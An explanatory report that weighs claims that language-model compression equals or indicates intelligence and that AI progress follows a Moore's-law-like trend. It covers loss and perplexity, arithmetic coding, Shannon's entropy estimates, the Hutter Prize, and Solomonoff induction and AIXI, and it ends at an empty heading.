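# Does Compressing Text Amount to Intelligence, and Is AI Scaling a New Moore's Law?

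## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but does not capture the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

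The exchange draws on an older idea about language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A good predictor of text is, mathematically, also a good compressor of it, and some researchers conclude that compressing well enough is intelligence, or at least measures it. Others deny both. A separate idea is that AI improves on a steady exponential curve, as computer chips did under Moore's law. That law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a regular interval, which was eventually about two years. METR (2025), a research group in Berkeley that tests AI systems, found that the length of the tasks AI can do was doubling about every seven months, and announced a kind of "Moore's Law for AI agents".

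### From a sentence to a file size

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It might split "The kettle is boiling." into five tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It might give 1/16 to "The", 1/1024 to "kettle" (because many nouns can follow "The"), 1/4 to "is", 1/8 to "boiling" and 1/2 to the full stop.

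The surprise at each token is minus the logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The five tokens therefore have surprises of 4, 10, 2, 3 and 1 bits, which total 20. Their average, 4 bits, is the loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. Practitioners mostly use natural logarithms, which give a loss of 2.77 for the same tokens. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, which here is 16, as if the model had been choosing among 16 equally likely tokens at every step. Large models with pages of preceding text do far better than this example. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99, in natural logarithms, on its main test set for GPT-3.5, the model under the original ChatGPT. That is a perplexity of about 2.7.

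Now the compression. At the usual eight bits (one byte) per character, the sentence's 22 characters take up 176 bits. A technique from the 1970s, arithmetic coding, does better by using the model's probabilities. It lays out every possible text along the line from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as wide as the probability that the model assigns to it, and writes down a binary number that falls in the right stretch. Wide stretches need few digits. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the five token probabilities, 1 in 2 to the power of 20, and the code is at most two bits longer than the summed surprise, a bound that Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, set out for any text. So 22 bits are enough. A recipient who runs the same model can turn those bits back into exactly the original sentence, which is what makes the compression lossless.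 (The recipient must already have the model, and the 22 bits do not include its size.)

Dividing the 20 bits of surprise by the 22 bytes of raw text gives 0.91 bits per byte. Bits per byte is more useful than loss per token for comparing two models, because different models split text into different tokens.

Now suppose the preceding sentence was "She went to make tea." A model that associates tea with kettles might give "kettle" a probability of 1/16, which shortens the word's code from 10 bits to 4. The coding technique is unchanged, so the saving comes entirely from something the model learned about kitchens, or perhaps only about how people write about kitchens. Much of the dispute over compression and intelligence is about whether that difference matters.

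### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, a training procedure runs the model through a body of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to give slightly more probability to the tokens that actually came next. In doing so, it reduces a quantity called the loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out that standard language-model training therefore has a maximum-compression objective, even if nobody uses the model to compress files.

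Pretraining produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions in the same style. Developers then train it further, mainly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem, a grader scores the outcome, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to a good score more likely. The loss figures that Pachocki and Kaplan exchanged describe models after pretraining but before RL, so they don't reflect anything RL adds.

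Pachocki and Kaplan describe RL's contribution with different verbs. Pachocki writes that RL and similar techniques *elicit* latent capabilities that pretraining has already put into the model, while Kaplan describes the RL stage as *teaching* models to solve science problems and write code. If the abilities are all there before RL, loss is the number to watch, but if RL creates a good share of them, a developer could build a much more capable system at the same loss.

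### Three strengths of the compression claim

People mean different things when they connect compression with intelligence. This report distinguishes three versions of the claim, called identity, sufficiency and indicator.

**Identity** is the view that compression *is* intelligence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces this view from Claude Shannon's 1948 work on coding, through a 1999 proposal to use text compression as an intelligence test, to the Hutter Prize of 2006, which pays people for compressing a file of Wikipedia text. The prize rests on the premise, as *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) puts it, that the ability to compress information "is equivalent to intelligence". A single clear case of one without the other would refute the identity claim. The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) offer such a case in *Why We Care About Understanding*. Johannes Kepler reduced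 two decades of planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the observations by copying them out in shorthand, but would not have understood the planets any better as a result. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is the "shadow" that understanding casts, so the two are closely connected but not identical.

A defender can reply that the stenographer is a bad compressor and that only the very best compression counts. But Mazor and colleagues proved that, for some artificial sources of data, an efficient program compresses as well as possible while every efficient next-token predictor does badly. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography depends), and most experts believe that they do. Prediction and compression are equivalent only for compressors that keep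 texts in alphabetical order, as arithmetic coding does. We can infer little about ordinary English from the theorem, since the troublesome data come from a cryptographic construction. But it does mean that the best compressor and the best predictor are not always the same, so anyone who equates intelligence with one of them has to say which.

*AGI as Second Being* (2025) makes a weaker objection, that Newton's "force" and Einstein's curved spacetime were new concepts and not refinements of compression. They may well have been both, since Newton's laws also let astronomers replace thick books of coordinates with a few parameters per planet.

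**Sufficiency** is the view that training for prediction is enough to produce intelligence, whatever intelligence is. Its best-known advocate is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose argument Queloz and Beckmann retell. He argues that to do more than guess the name the detective reads out on the last page of a crime novel, a predictor has to work out the facts, the lies and the motives. Text contains many passages like this, so training a system to predict all of it pushes the system to model the world the text describes.

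If models still lack an ability as loss keeps falling, or acquire it only through some other kind of training, that would count against sufficiency. But a defender can always answer that the loss was not yet low enough. Unless someone says in advance which ability should appear by which loss, no result can refute the claim. For example, Sutskever himself told Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they carry over less of what they have learned to new cases. Perfect prediction could still be sufficient if he is right, but it would be harder to argue that the prediction achievable in practice is.

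The **indicator** claim, the most modest version, is that compression tracks intelligence closely enough for one to infer a model's intelligence from how well it compresses. It needs no theory of what intelligence is, only an accepted way of testing for it. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plotted models' average scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, against the bits per character they needed for fresh text, and the points fell close to a straight line. A set of models that ranked in one order by loss and in another by ability would count against the claim. Pachocki concedes a source of such cases in a list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* reproduces: chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity at all. So the claim probably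 has to be limited to comparisons between base models, or between models with similar later training.

If compression were identical to intelligence, it would also be sufficient for intelligence and a good indicator of it. Arguments on the subject most often go wrong by assuming the reverse, that a good indicator must also be sufficient or identical. A developer with more money buys more computing power, better data and more elaborate later training at the same time, so loss and test scores could improve together for years without one causing the other. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this doubt about Pachocki's report that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

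### Two forms of the Moore's law claim

As a **description**, the claim is that past AI progress has come in regular doublings. The main evidence is METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person takes. When METR (2026) revised its estimates, it again found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025.

The word "regular" needs testing. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Arithmetic on those four points gives successive doubling times of about six months, under four months and three months. The last figure is very uncertain because METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5 is held at 3 hours, that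 range allows any doubling time from six weeks to eight months.

Other measures also point to a change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in late 2026 that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice (range about 1.3 to 3 times) their rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Acceleration counts against a "new Moore's law" just as a slowdown would, because Moore's law described a steady doubling interval.

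*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody can say AI improves "exponentially" without a scale on which each step means the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius means the same amount of "hotter", and that no such scale exists for AI capability. A time horizon can double because it is measured in hours, which are equal units, but that does not necessarily mean a system with twice the horizon is twice as capable.

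As a **forecast**, the claim is that the doublings will continue. Even a perfect record of past doublings does not establish this, and the forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* works through a case, which its author considers unlikely, in which a horizon of 87 hours doubles every month. After seven months it reaches 11,136 hours, more than five years of full-time work. With METR's seven-month doubling time, it would reach only 174 hours, about a month of work. A reason to expect that whatever drove the doublings will run out would count against the forecast, as would a series of new models far from the trend line.

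### Exponential trends, power laws and where the claims meet

An exponential trend relates a quantity to time. Over any fixed number of months, the quantity is multiplied by a fixed factor, which gives a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. A power law relates a quantity to a resource, such as computing power. Each time the resource is multiplied by a fixed factor, the quantity is multiplied by another fixed factor, however long that takes.

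Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's loss by 10 percent (strictly, the part of the loss above the floor that remains even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly random). Halving the loss then takes between six and seven such increases, or nearly four million times the computing power, so the returns on added computing power diminish steeply. Yet if developers raise their computing power tenfold every two years, the loss falls by 10 percent every two years, which is an exponential trend in time. That trend would end if spending stopped growing, even though the power law would still hold.

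Scaling laws, the formulas that researchers fit to relate a model's loss to its size, data or computing power, are mostly power laws of this kind. A developer who knows next year's computing budget can use a scaling law to estimate next year's loss. Anyone who also accepts that loss tracks intelligence can combine the two claims and read the loss curve as a forecast of intelligence. Pachocki does this in a passage that thezvi quotes, where he expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of 0.68 to 0.7 but admits that he does not know what they will be.

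This step requires only the indicator claim, not the identity claim. But the indicator claim has to hold at losses that no model has reached yet, and so far the gain in ability for a given drop in loss has varied. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, OpenAI's loss figure fell about 8 percent, from about 0.99 to about 0.91, while by Lee's figures the time horizon grew eightfold, from 30 seconds to 4 minutes. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, the horizon grew by a factor of 90, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, while the loss hardly moved. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may make that comparison somewhat less reliable. Thezvi nonetheless attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years to training after pretraining and to the shift to reasoning models.

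## Measuring how well a language model compresses

Every loss figure in this dispute can also be read as a compressed file size. This follows from Claude Shannon's 1948 proof that, in the best possible code, an event of probability p takes −log2 p bits. The formula comes from the limited supply of short code words. Half of all binary strings begin with 0, so a code that assigns "0" to one message has used up half of the supply, and every other message's code word has to begin with 1. In general, a code word of L bits uses up 1/2^L of the supply. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, and the average length is smallest when each message's share equals its probability. A message with probability 1/8 should therefore get 3 bits.

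Real probabilities rarely correspond to a whole number of bits. A token with probability 0.9, for example, should take about 0.15 bits, but a code word must be at least one bit long. Rounding up to a whole bit at every token would lose most of the compression that a good model makes possible. Arithmetic coding avoids this by encoding the whole text as a single number.

### Arithmetic coding step by step

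Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The encoder starts with the line from 0 to 1 and narrows it once per token.

1. It divides the line among all possible first tokens, in a fixed order and in proportion to their probabilities. The actual first token gets half of the line, say from 0.5 to 1.
2. It divides that half among all possible second tokens. The actual one gets a quarter of it, say from 0.5 to 0.625.
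3. The third token gets half of what is left, say from 0.5625 to 0.625.
4. The fourth gets an eighth of that, say from 0.578125 to 0.5859375, a stretch 1/128 wide.

The numbers in the last stretch are exactly those whose binary digits begin 0.1001010, so the encoder writes 1001010. This code is 7 bits long, which equals the sum of the four surprises (1 + 2 + 1 + 3). Most stretches don't match a single set of opening binary digits exactly, so a code can be up to two bits longer than the total surprise.

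The decoder reads the same number, which lies in the upper half of the line, and so writes down the first token. It then runs the model with that token as context, divides the upper half as the encoder did, and repeats the process until the text reaches the length the sender specified. The encoder and decoder must compute identical probabilities, because a tiny rounding difference on one machine can make the decoder choose the wrong stretch and garble the rest of the text.

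A worse model might give the same four tokens probabilities of 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The code then grows to 2 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11 bits, and the loss rises from 1.75 to 2.75 bits per token. Each extra bit of loss per token doubles the perplexity, here from 3.4 to 6.7. A single confident mistake can add even more bits. A model that matches the first one on three tokens but gives the last a probability of 1/1024 needs 14 bits.

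A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* did this with gzip, a common program that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies. The fewer bits a candidate byte adds to the compressed file, the higher the probability it gets. The paper had gzip and Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), continue each row of pixels in a photograph from its left part. Both produced incoherent continuations, but Chinchilla's were much less noisy.

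### How predictable is English?

A perfect predictor's expected loss is the entropy of the text, also called the irreducible loss. An actual model's expected loss is the entropy plus a nonnegative penalty for the model's errors. So a measured loss gives an upper bound on the entropy, but we can't tell from it how much of the loss is penalty.

In 1951 Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess letters. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* describes one experiment in which a subject saw 100 characters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and guessed the next character until correct. Shannon needed only the number of guesses at each step. Those numbers carry the same information as the text, because an identical twin of the subject, guessing in the same order, could rebuild the text from them alone.

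Shannon proved that if p_r is the share of characters that took r guesses, the entropy is at most the sum of p_r × log2(1/p_r) and at least the sum of r × (p_r − p_(r+1)) × log2 r. If three quarters of the characters took one guess, an eighth took two and an eighth took three, the bounds would be 1.06 and 0.59 bits per character. They are far apart because the guesses reveal which character the subject thought most likely, but not how much more likely it seemed than the others. Shannon's range for English was about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

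In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) measured the probabilities people assign to the next symbol by having them bet on it. The odds were 27-for-1 because there were 27 possible symbols, the 26 letters and the space. Someone who stakes a third of their money on the right letter ends up with nine times as much. Dividing that growth by 27 gives the probability they assigned to the letter, 1/3, which corresponds to log2 3, or 1.58 bits. Experiments with people have typically given estimates of 1 to 1.5 bits per character for English.

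Large models now do much better than that. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites figures of 0.55 bits per byte for DeepSeek V3 and 0.54 for Llama 3.1 405B on excerpts from the Pile, a mixed collection of text. Both are below the bottom of Shannon's range. This doesn't refute Shannon, since the text is different and the models may have seen some of it in training. Another reason for the lower figures is that distant context helps prediction more than Shannon thought. He believed that the entropy per character levelled off after about 100 characters of context, but *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, 2025) reports that for many texts the code length under language models keeps falling until at least 10,000 characters.

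That makes the irreducible loss hard to determine. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) explains that even an ideal predictor's code length approaches the true entropy rate only as the context grows without limit. At long contexts, the measurements already carry noise of about 0.02 bits per character. To get closer, Badger and Neligeorge add a second network that reads the whole passage, including the part still to come, and gives the predictor a short summary. They count the summary's bits in the total, so the result is still a valid code length, and they report that this design compresses better than an ordinary model for the same training effort. The result is still an upper bound, though, and nobody has measured the irreducible loss itself.

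### Text models on pictures and sound

If a model is tested only on the kind of text it trained on, its compression score may reflect little more than familiarity. In 2023, *Language Modeling Is Compression* tested Chinchilla on a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The paper's detailed results show that Chinchilla shrank the images to 48.0 percent of their size and the speech to 21.0 percent. (The abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4 percent.) PNG, a standard image format, shrank the images to 58.5 percent, and FLAC, a standard audio format, shrank the speech to 30.3 percent. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text and its parameters stayed fixed during the test, so it must have picked up the patterns in each piece as it processed it. A small model trained only on Wikipedia shrank Wikipedia text to 17 percent of its size but more than doubled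 the size of the images.

I would not rely too heavily on this result, because later tests mostly found the opposite. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to compress greyscale news photographs, which grew to 182 percent of their original size. The same model had shrunk image patches to 53 percent in the 2023 study. The photographs differed, but the bigger cause is probably the input format. Li and colleagues entered each byte as a special token reserved for raw bytes, and such tokens are presumably rare in a text model's training data.

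Sound quality matters too. The speech in the 2023 study had 8 bits per sample, while a CD has 16. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, found that Llama 2 compressed audio less than FLAC did in nearly every comparison. It shrank CD-quality commercial music by a factor of 1.26, compared with 1.74 for FLAC. Models that Long and colleagues trained on audio beat FLAC by 18 percent on average at 16 bits but did 9 percent worse than FLAC at 24 bits, perhaps because the lowest bits are mostly noise that no model can predict. Text models can evidently pick up some unfamiliar patterns as they process a file, but it goes too far to call them general-purpose compressors.

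### Counting the model

All of these figures ignore the size of the model, which invites an obvious trick: a "model" that contains a copy of Wikipedia can give every token of Wikipedia a probability near 1 and compress it to almost nothing. *Language Modeling Is Compression* therefore also reports results with the model included, at two bytes per parameter. For a billion bytes of Wikipedia text, as a percentage of the original size:

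| Compressor | Text alone | Text plus model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Small Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla, which uses the Transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, falls from first place to last when its parameters count toward the compressed size. They fill 140 gigabytes, and Chinchilla saves only 0.24 gigabytes per gigabyte of text compared with gzip, so it would have to compress nearly 600 gigabytes to break even. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data, is the ideal limit of this accounting.

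Someone who wants to store a single file should include the model's size in the compressed total. When measuring how well a model predicts, though, they can leave it out if the test text is new, because having memorised old text then doesn't help.

The compressed size can also account for the model without including all its parameters. The sender and the recipient start from the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first stretch of text, trains the model on it, encodes the next stretch with the improved model, and so on. The recipient decodes each stretch and trains on it in exactly the same way, which produces the same improved model for decoding the next. The sender transmits only the coded text and the training program, but decoding is slow because the recipient has to repeat the entire training run. The score now also depends on how fast the model learns, because it adds up the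 losses from the whole run, including the high early ones. If two models end up equally good, the one that learned faster produces the smaller file.

Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, used this method to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105,388,353 bytes. The full model's 163 million parameters would take up 326 million bytes at two bytes each, three times the size of the whole package. The package does include a 4.33-megabyte starter model trained in advance, which reduced the total only slightly. A version without it came to 105.98 megabytes, as Tom's Hardware reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*. A larger starter cut the coded text to 99.17 megabytes, but its parameters took up more space than it saved. Compressing and decompressing the file each took about a week on two high-end Nvidia B200 chips.

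### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize applies this accounting under tight limits. Entrants compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. The rules count the combined size of the zipped compression program and a self-extracting archive, and they forbid graphics chips, outside data and more than 10 gigabytes of memory. The time limit is 70,000 hours divided by the machine's score on a standard speed test, or about 49 hours on one core of the organisers' Intel laptop. A new record earns a percentage of €500,000 equal to its percentage improvement over the old one, which must be at least 1 percent. The winner has to publish the source code.

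The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* listed Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll first in its record table in April 2026. Their September 2024 program compressed the prize's text to 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte. This 1.59 percent improvement won them €7,950. Newer submissions such as *cmix-obias* may have beaten it since.

Orav and Knoll's changes, listed in *fx2-cmix*, include a transformation made for Wikipedia's format and a new order for the articles. The rules allow this, and they don't even require a program to work on any file except enwik9. In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) suspects that recent entries are overfitted to that file and asks whether a better score really means more intelligence. The suspicion seems fair to me, because after twenty years of work on the same billion bytes, entrants must have learned a good deal about them.

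Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a sister contest, ranks programs on the same file without limits on hardware or time, and also counts the size of the decompressor. In March 2026 the leading result was 107.3 megabytes. By 19 November, according to Tom's Hardware, cmix-neif 2.0 had reached 89.35 megabytes, and all twelve programs ahead of tufazip combined a Transformer with hand-built prediction rules. Hand-built rules therefore still contribute something that a Transformer doesn't learn from a single gigabyte of text.

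The new leader, cmix-neif, compresses to 8.9 percent of the original size with everything included, the same percentage that Llama 2 reached with its parameters left out. Yet Llama 2 can answer questions about chemistry, which cmix-neif, a file compressor, cannot do. This is strong evidence against the idea that equal compression means equal intelligence.

### Choices that change the ranking

A defender of the compression claim could fairly object that Llama 2 had to start afresh every 2,048 bytes, while cmix-neif could use everything it had already processed. Cutting text into short pieces leaves the start of each piece with almost no context, which hurts ordinary compressors too. *Language Modeling Is Compression* reports that gzip compressed Wikipedia to 32.3 percent of its original size, but only to 48.1 percent when it had to work in 2,048-byte pieces.

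Li and colleagues' measurements show how unequal context can reverse a ranking. When each model had 2,000 tokens of context, Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia articles from 2023 to 7.54 percent of their original size, and Mistral, a model of similar size, compressed them to 7.64 percent. Llama 2 also did better when both had 4,000 tokens. But Mistral also accepts 8,000 tokens, which brought it to 7.46 percent, so a tester who gave Mistral its longer context and left Llama 2 at 2,000 would have wrongly ranked Mistral first. A sliding window reduces the problem. The tester moves through the text 512 tokens at a time, scoring only those 512 with the preceding 1,536 as context, instead of cutting the text into separate pieces. This took about four times as much computing and gave both models better results than any of the longer fixed pieces.

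The test text should also be new to the model. The largest model in the original LLaMA series, with 65 billion parameters, compressed Wikipedia articles from 2017 to 2022 to about 3.6 percent of their original size and those from 2023, after its training data ended, to 4.7 percent. Gzip did no worse on the 2023 articles, so the text had not become harder to compress. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's compression worsened far less, which suggests that the larger model's earlier score depended more on memorized text. Even the 2023 figure probably overstates how well the larger model compresses new text, because Li and colleagues followed the same 500 articles from month to month, and a new version of an old article is mostly old text. News stories are a stricter test, and the larger model compressed them to 8.0 percent.

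Which of two models compresses better can also depend on the kind of text. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on programs, compresses code to 3.1 percent of its original size, compared with 4.3 percent for Llama 2. On Wikipedia it does worse, at 9.4 percent compared with 7.3.

A sample can also be too small. Llama 2 and Mistral differ by only 0.008 bits per byte on the 2023 Wikipedia text. If the surprise at each token typically varies by 3 bits around its average, and a token is four bytes long, a sample of 1,000 tokens has a margin of error of about 0.024 bits per byte, three times the gap. With 100,000 tokens the margin falls to 0.0024, but in practice a tester needs more tokens because neighbouring ones are not independent. Scoring both models on the same passages helps, because a hard passage then raises both scores.

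How models rank also depends on the unit. In Li and colleagues' results, Qwen ranks last of five models by bits per token, at 2.75, and ChatGLM3 ranks third, at 2.70. By bits per byte, Qwen ranks third, at 0.62, and ChatGLM3 ranks last, at 0.67. Qwen has a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, and its tokens are longer on average, so each is harder to predict, but the text contains fewer of them.

Dividing a loss measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) converts it to bits. The loss of about 0.76 that Pachocki links to groundbreaking mathematics becomes 1.10 bits per token. Dividing again by the average number of bytes per token gives bits per byte. Assuming four bytes per token, the result is about 0.27, which would compress a file to 3.4 percent of its original size. With the tokenizer that Badger and Neligeorge used, however, tokens averaged 3.92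 bytes on general web text but only 2.82 on mathematical text, so the same loss would mean 0.28 bits per byte on web text and 0.39 on mathematical text.

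## Checking the argument from ideal prediction to intelligence

A compression score shows how well a model predicts, but it doesn't explain why good prediction should amount to intelligence. The most developed answer comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that treats programs as descriptions of data. The argument has five steps:

1. Every piece of data has a Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it.
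2. A predictor that weighs every possible program by its shortness makes only a limited total error on any source that a computer could simulate. This method is Solomonoff induction.
3. Adding planning to that predictor gives AIXI, an ideal agent that acts to collect as much reward as possible.
4. Intelligence is the ability to collect reward across all environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simple ones. By this definition, AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible.
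5. Training a large network to predict varied data approximates Solomonoff induction, so a lower loss brings a model closer to the ideal.

The first three steps rest on widely accepted definitions and theorems. Step 4 is a proposal about what "intelligence" should mean, and step 5 is a conjecture about real networks.

### Shortest programs and a limit on total error

A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line loop can print it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even 10 bits shorter than itself.

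Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction in 1964. The method starts with every possible program and gives each a weight of 1/2^L, where L is the program's length in bits. As data arrive, it discards every program whose output doesn't match them. The probability of each possible next symbol is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that output it. Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only three programs remain, with invented lengths of 10, 13 and 14 bits. The 10-bit program outputs a 0 next, and the other two output a 1. The three weights are in the ratio 16 to 2 to 1, so the probability of a 0 is 16/19, or 84 percent. If a 0 does come next, the method discards the two longer programs.

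The total error has a limit. Suppose a program of N bits generates the data, and the method always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The weights sum to at most 1 at the start, and the true program always keeps its weight of 1/2^N. The total can therefore halve at most N times, so the method makes at most N mistakes, however long the sequence.

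*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) states a similar bound for sources with some randomness. It limits the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next symbol, added up over every step. Over an infinite sequence, the expected sum is at most K(μ) × ln 2, where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source μ and ln 2 is about 0.69. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the limit is 693. Being off by 0.1 on a binary symbol adds 0.02 to the sum, so the predictor can make about 35,000 errors of that size on average. The bound doesn't limit how late in the sequence they can occur.

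### From prediction to an ideal agent

In 2000, Marcus Hutter, who later founded the Hutter Prize, extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, applies the same weighting to environments, which are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. Before each action, AIXI calculates the total reward each course of action would bring in every environment that fits its history, and averages the results by weight. It then takes the action with the highest average.

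Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain that this also determines when AIXI explores, because an action that reveals something useful raises the reward it can expect later. No other agent gets a higher weighted average reward across environments, though some can do better than AIXI in particular environments.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter made that average their definition of intelligence:

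Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit of its complexity, K(μ). The sum Σ runs over all computable environments, and the result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight falls steeply as environments become more complex. An environment of 3 bits can add up to 1/8 to the score, and one of 20 bits about a millionth. Even the most compact chess programs take up a few thousand bits, so on an ordinary machine perfect chess would add less to the score than a minute improvement at a trivial guessing game. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. One could count only tasks of human interest, but such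 a hard restriction gives up many of AIXI's guarantees. A defender can answer that an agent good at learning in simple worlds will probably be good at learning chess too, which may be true but doesn't follow from the formula.

### Sutskever's case for compressing everything together

Ilya Sutskever tried to connect this theory to actual training in "An Observation on Generalization", a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023. He began by noting that learning theory explains why a model trained on labelled examples should do well on new examples of the same kind, but that no comparable theory explained why learning to predict unlabelled data should make a model better at some other task.

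Sutskever's answer was to imagine compressing both datasets into one file. Suppose X alone shrinks to 900 kilobytes and Y alone to 300, but the two together shrink to 1,100. The 100 kilobytes saved are structure that X and Y share, which the compressor stores only once. The ideal is the shortest program that prints Y when given X, because that program makes the fullest possible use of X. Nobody knows how to feed a network an entire dataset as input, so he substituted joint compression. A network trained to predict X and Y together is compressing them together, and its training can be seen as a search for a short program in the network's weights.

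Sutskever cited as evidence iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that predicted images pixel by pixel. Versions that predicted pixels better also had internal features that were more useful to a simple classifier for recognising objects. He conceded that the compression theory doesn't explain why such a simple classifier can use those features so easily.

The talk gives a good reason to expect that predicting one thing will help with another. It does not establish how close an actual network comes to the ideal compressor, and the argument for step 5 works only if the two are reasonably close.

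### Why nobody can run the ideal

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute it for any string. A slightly longer program could then find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would be below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Every compressed file, together with its decompressor, gives an upper bound on the original file's complexity. The 89.35 megabytes that cmix-neif reached on the Hutter Prize's Wikipedia file is one such bound. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that any given formal system of mathematics can prove lower bounds on a particular string's complexity only up to a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits. So nobody can prove that a Hutter Prize record is close to the best possible.

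Complexity also depends on the machine, or programming language, used for the programs. Switching machines changes it by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant hardly matters for a gigabyte of text, but it can dominate the complexity of a short string, since one can always design a machine that prints a chosen string from a one-bit program.

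This is a serious problem for universal intelligence, which puts nearly all its weight on the shortest programs. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter constructed a machine on which the simplest environments give zero reward forever after any departure from some fixed behaviour. AIXI then never departs from that behaviour, however foolish it is, so it never learns that departing would not have led to zero reward. It still has the highest possible score on that machine.

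Solomonoff induction is short to describe, but Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no equally short program that can actually run comes close to it. Any computable predictor gets every symbol wrong on the sequence made by running it at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program that writes this sequence is just the predictor plus a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n.

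Legg also proved that once n passes a certain point, a given formal system can't prove that any particular predictor is that powerful. For reasonable choices of formal system and machine, that point is on the order of 1,000. He concluded that building very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental work, which fits how the field has developed.

The theorem doesn't explain why language models need billions of parameters, because Legg also showed that a simple learner is possible in principle for realistic data. One small, fixed program eventually learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, which covers practically anything that anyone could generate. The program is unusable because it learns by running every short program for an impractically long time.

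### What changes when computing time is limited

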